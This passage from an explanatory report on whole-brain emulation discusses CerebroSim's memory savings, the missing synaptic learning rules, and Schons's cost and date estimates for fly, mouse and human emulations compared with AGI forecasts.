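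The model can also save memory by regenerating each synapse from a random seed whenever its neuron fires, instead of storing it. In a test on less than 1 per cent of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original. The method works because the model's synapses are random and never change. An emulation would have to store its synapses, because a seed cannot reproduce measured connections or the changes made by learning.

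Feng and colleagues illustrate the model's behavior with the firing of 5,638 neurons in a healthy and an epileptic version. The healthy version fires more steadily, as expected. But they do not compare individual neurons with recordings from a person, and they acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and fMRI signals. CerebroSim has enough neurons to count as a whole brain and runs at the timescale of spikes, but it lacks the synapse-level connectome that an emulation requires. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues has hundreds of thousands of times fewer neurons but is closer to an emulation, because its connections come from a real brain.

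### Learning rules

Feng and colleagues left learning out because they consider the biological evidence too limited to specify its rules for a whole brain. Learning may be the hardest gap to fill. A network with fixed synapses can hold information only while activity sustains it, the way a fly's compass neurons keep track of the direction the fly is facing. A human emulation with fixed synapses might follow a conversation but could not remember it the next day.

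The survey's minimum conditions for an emulation do not include learning, so a model could meet them all and still have this defect. Schons sets a higher standard, requiring any viable emulation to include changes in wiring.

To find the learning rules, experimenters would have to watch the same synapses in a living animal for hours or days, along with the activity and neuromodulators that change them. The microscopes that map every synapse in a circuit work only on dead tissue. Recordings of activity are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's life in every species Zanichelli and colleagues cover. For larval zebrafish, they found no substantial data on how synapses change. Modellers therefore still choose learning rules by hand, as Asis and Minnick and colleagues did for the fly.

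A slightly wrong learning rule could pass every short test. If it strengthened certain synapses by 0.1 per cent too much each hour, the error would be too small to notice after an hour, but after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, those synapses would be 2.7 times too strong. Real neurons have mechanisms that limit such drift, and a model would need them too. But learning rules probably vary less between individuals than wiring does, so neuroscientists might need to work out most of them only once per species.

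### When an emulation might arrive

Schons gives these estimates for a first convincing emulation:

| Brain | Cost | Date | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or larval fish | about $100 million | 2029 to 2034 | no estimate |
| Mouse | about $1 billion | 2030s | ten times the cost and ten years later |
| Human | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s | ten times the cost and 20 to 50 years later |

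He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and they assume that someone has already emulated a smaller brain. They are for generic brains built from many individuals' data, so the emulations would not preserve a particular person's memories. He expects a first human connectome to cost $100 billion with current equipment, which is more than the human budget, so that budget depends on scanning becoming several times cheaper.

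In March 2026 Eon Systems, the company that claimed to have uploaded a fly, said it aimed to emulate a mouse within two years. BRAIN CONNECTS plans to have scanned only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by then. Unless another project scans the rest much faster, a mouse model in 2028 would have to use estimated wiring for most of the brain, as CerebroSim does.

Better AI could speed up tracing and model fitting, but Schons doubts that it would speed up the whole process as much. Fixing, staining and scanning tissue takes time however much computing power is available, and so do animal experiments. A 2026 memo on emulation and AI strategy, written partly with an AI model, predicts that human emulation will come only after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The memo's view of emulation relies heavily on Schons and the 2025 survey,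 so it is not independent support for his dates.

Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032, according to the site's list of questions on AGI (July 2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. That forecast uses a demanding definition of AGI and assumes that AGI arrives this century. If the Metaculus forecast is right, AGI would come about 15 years before a human emulation, even on Schons's optimistic schedule. If the panel is right, the two could arrive at about the same time, but only if the emulation avoids the delays of 20 to 50 years that Schons considers possible.
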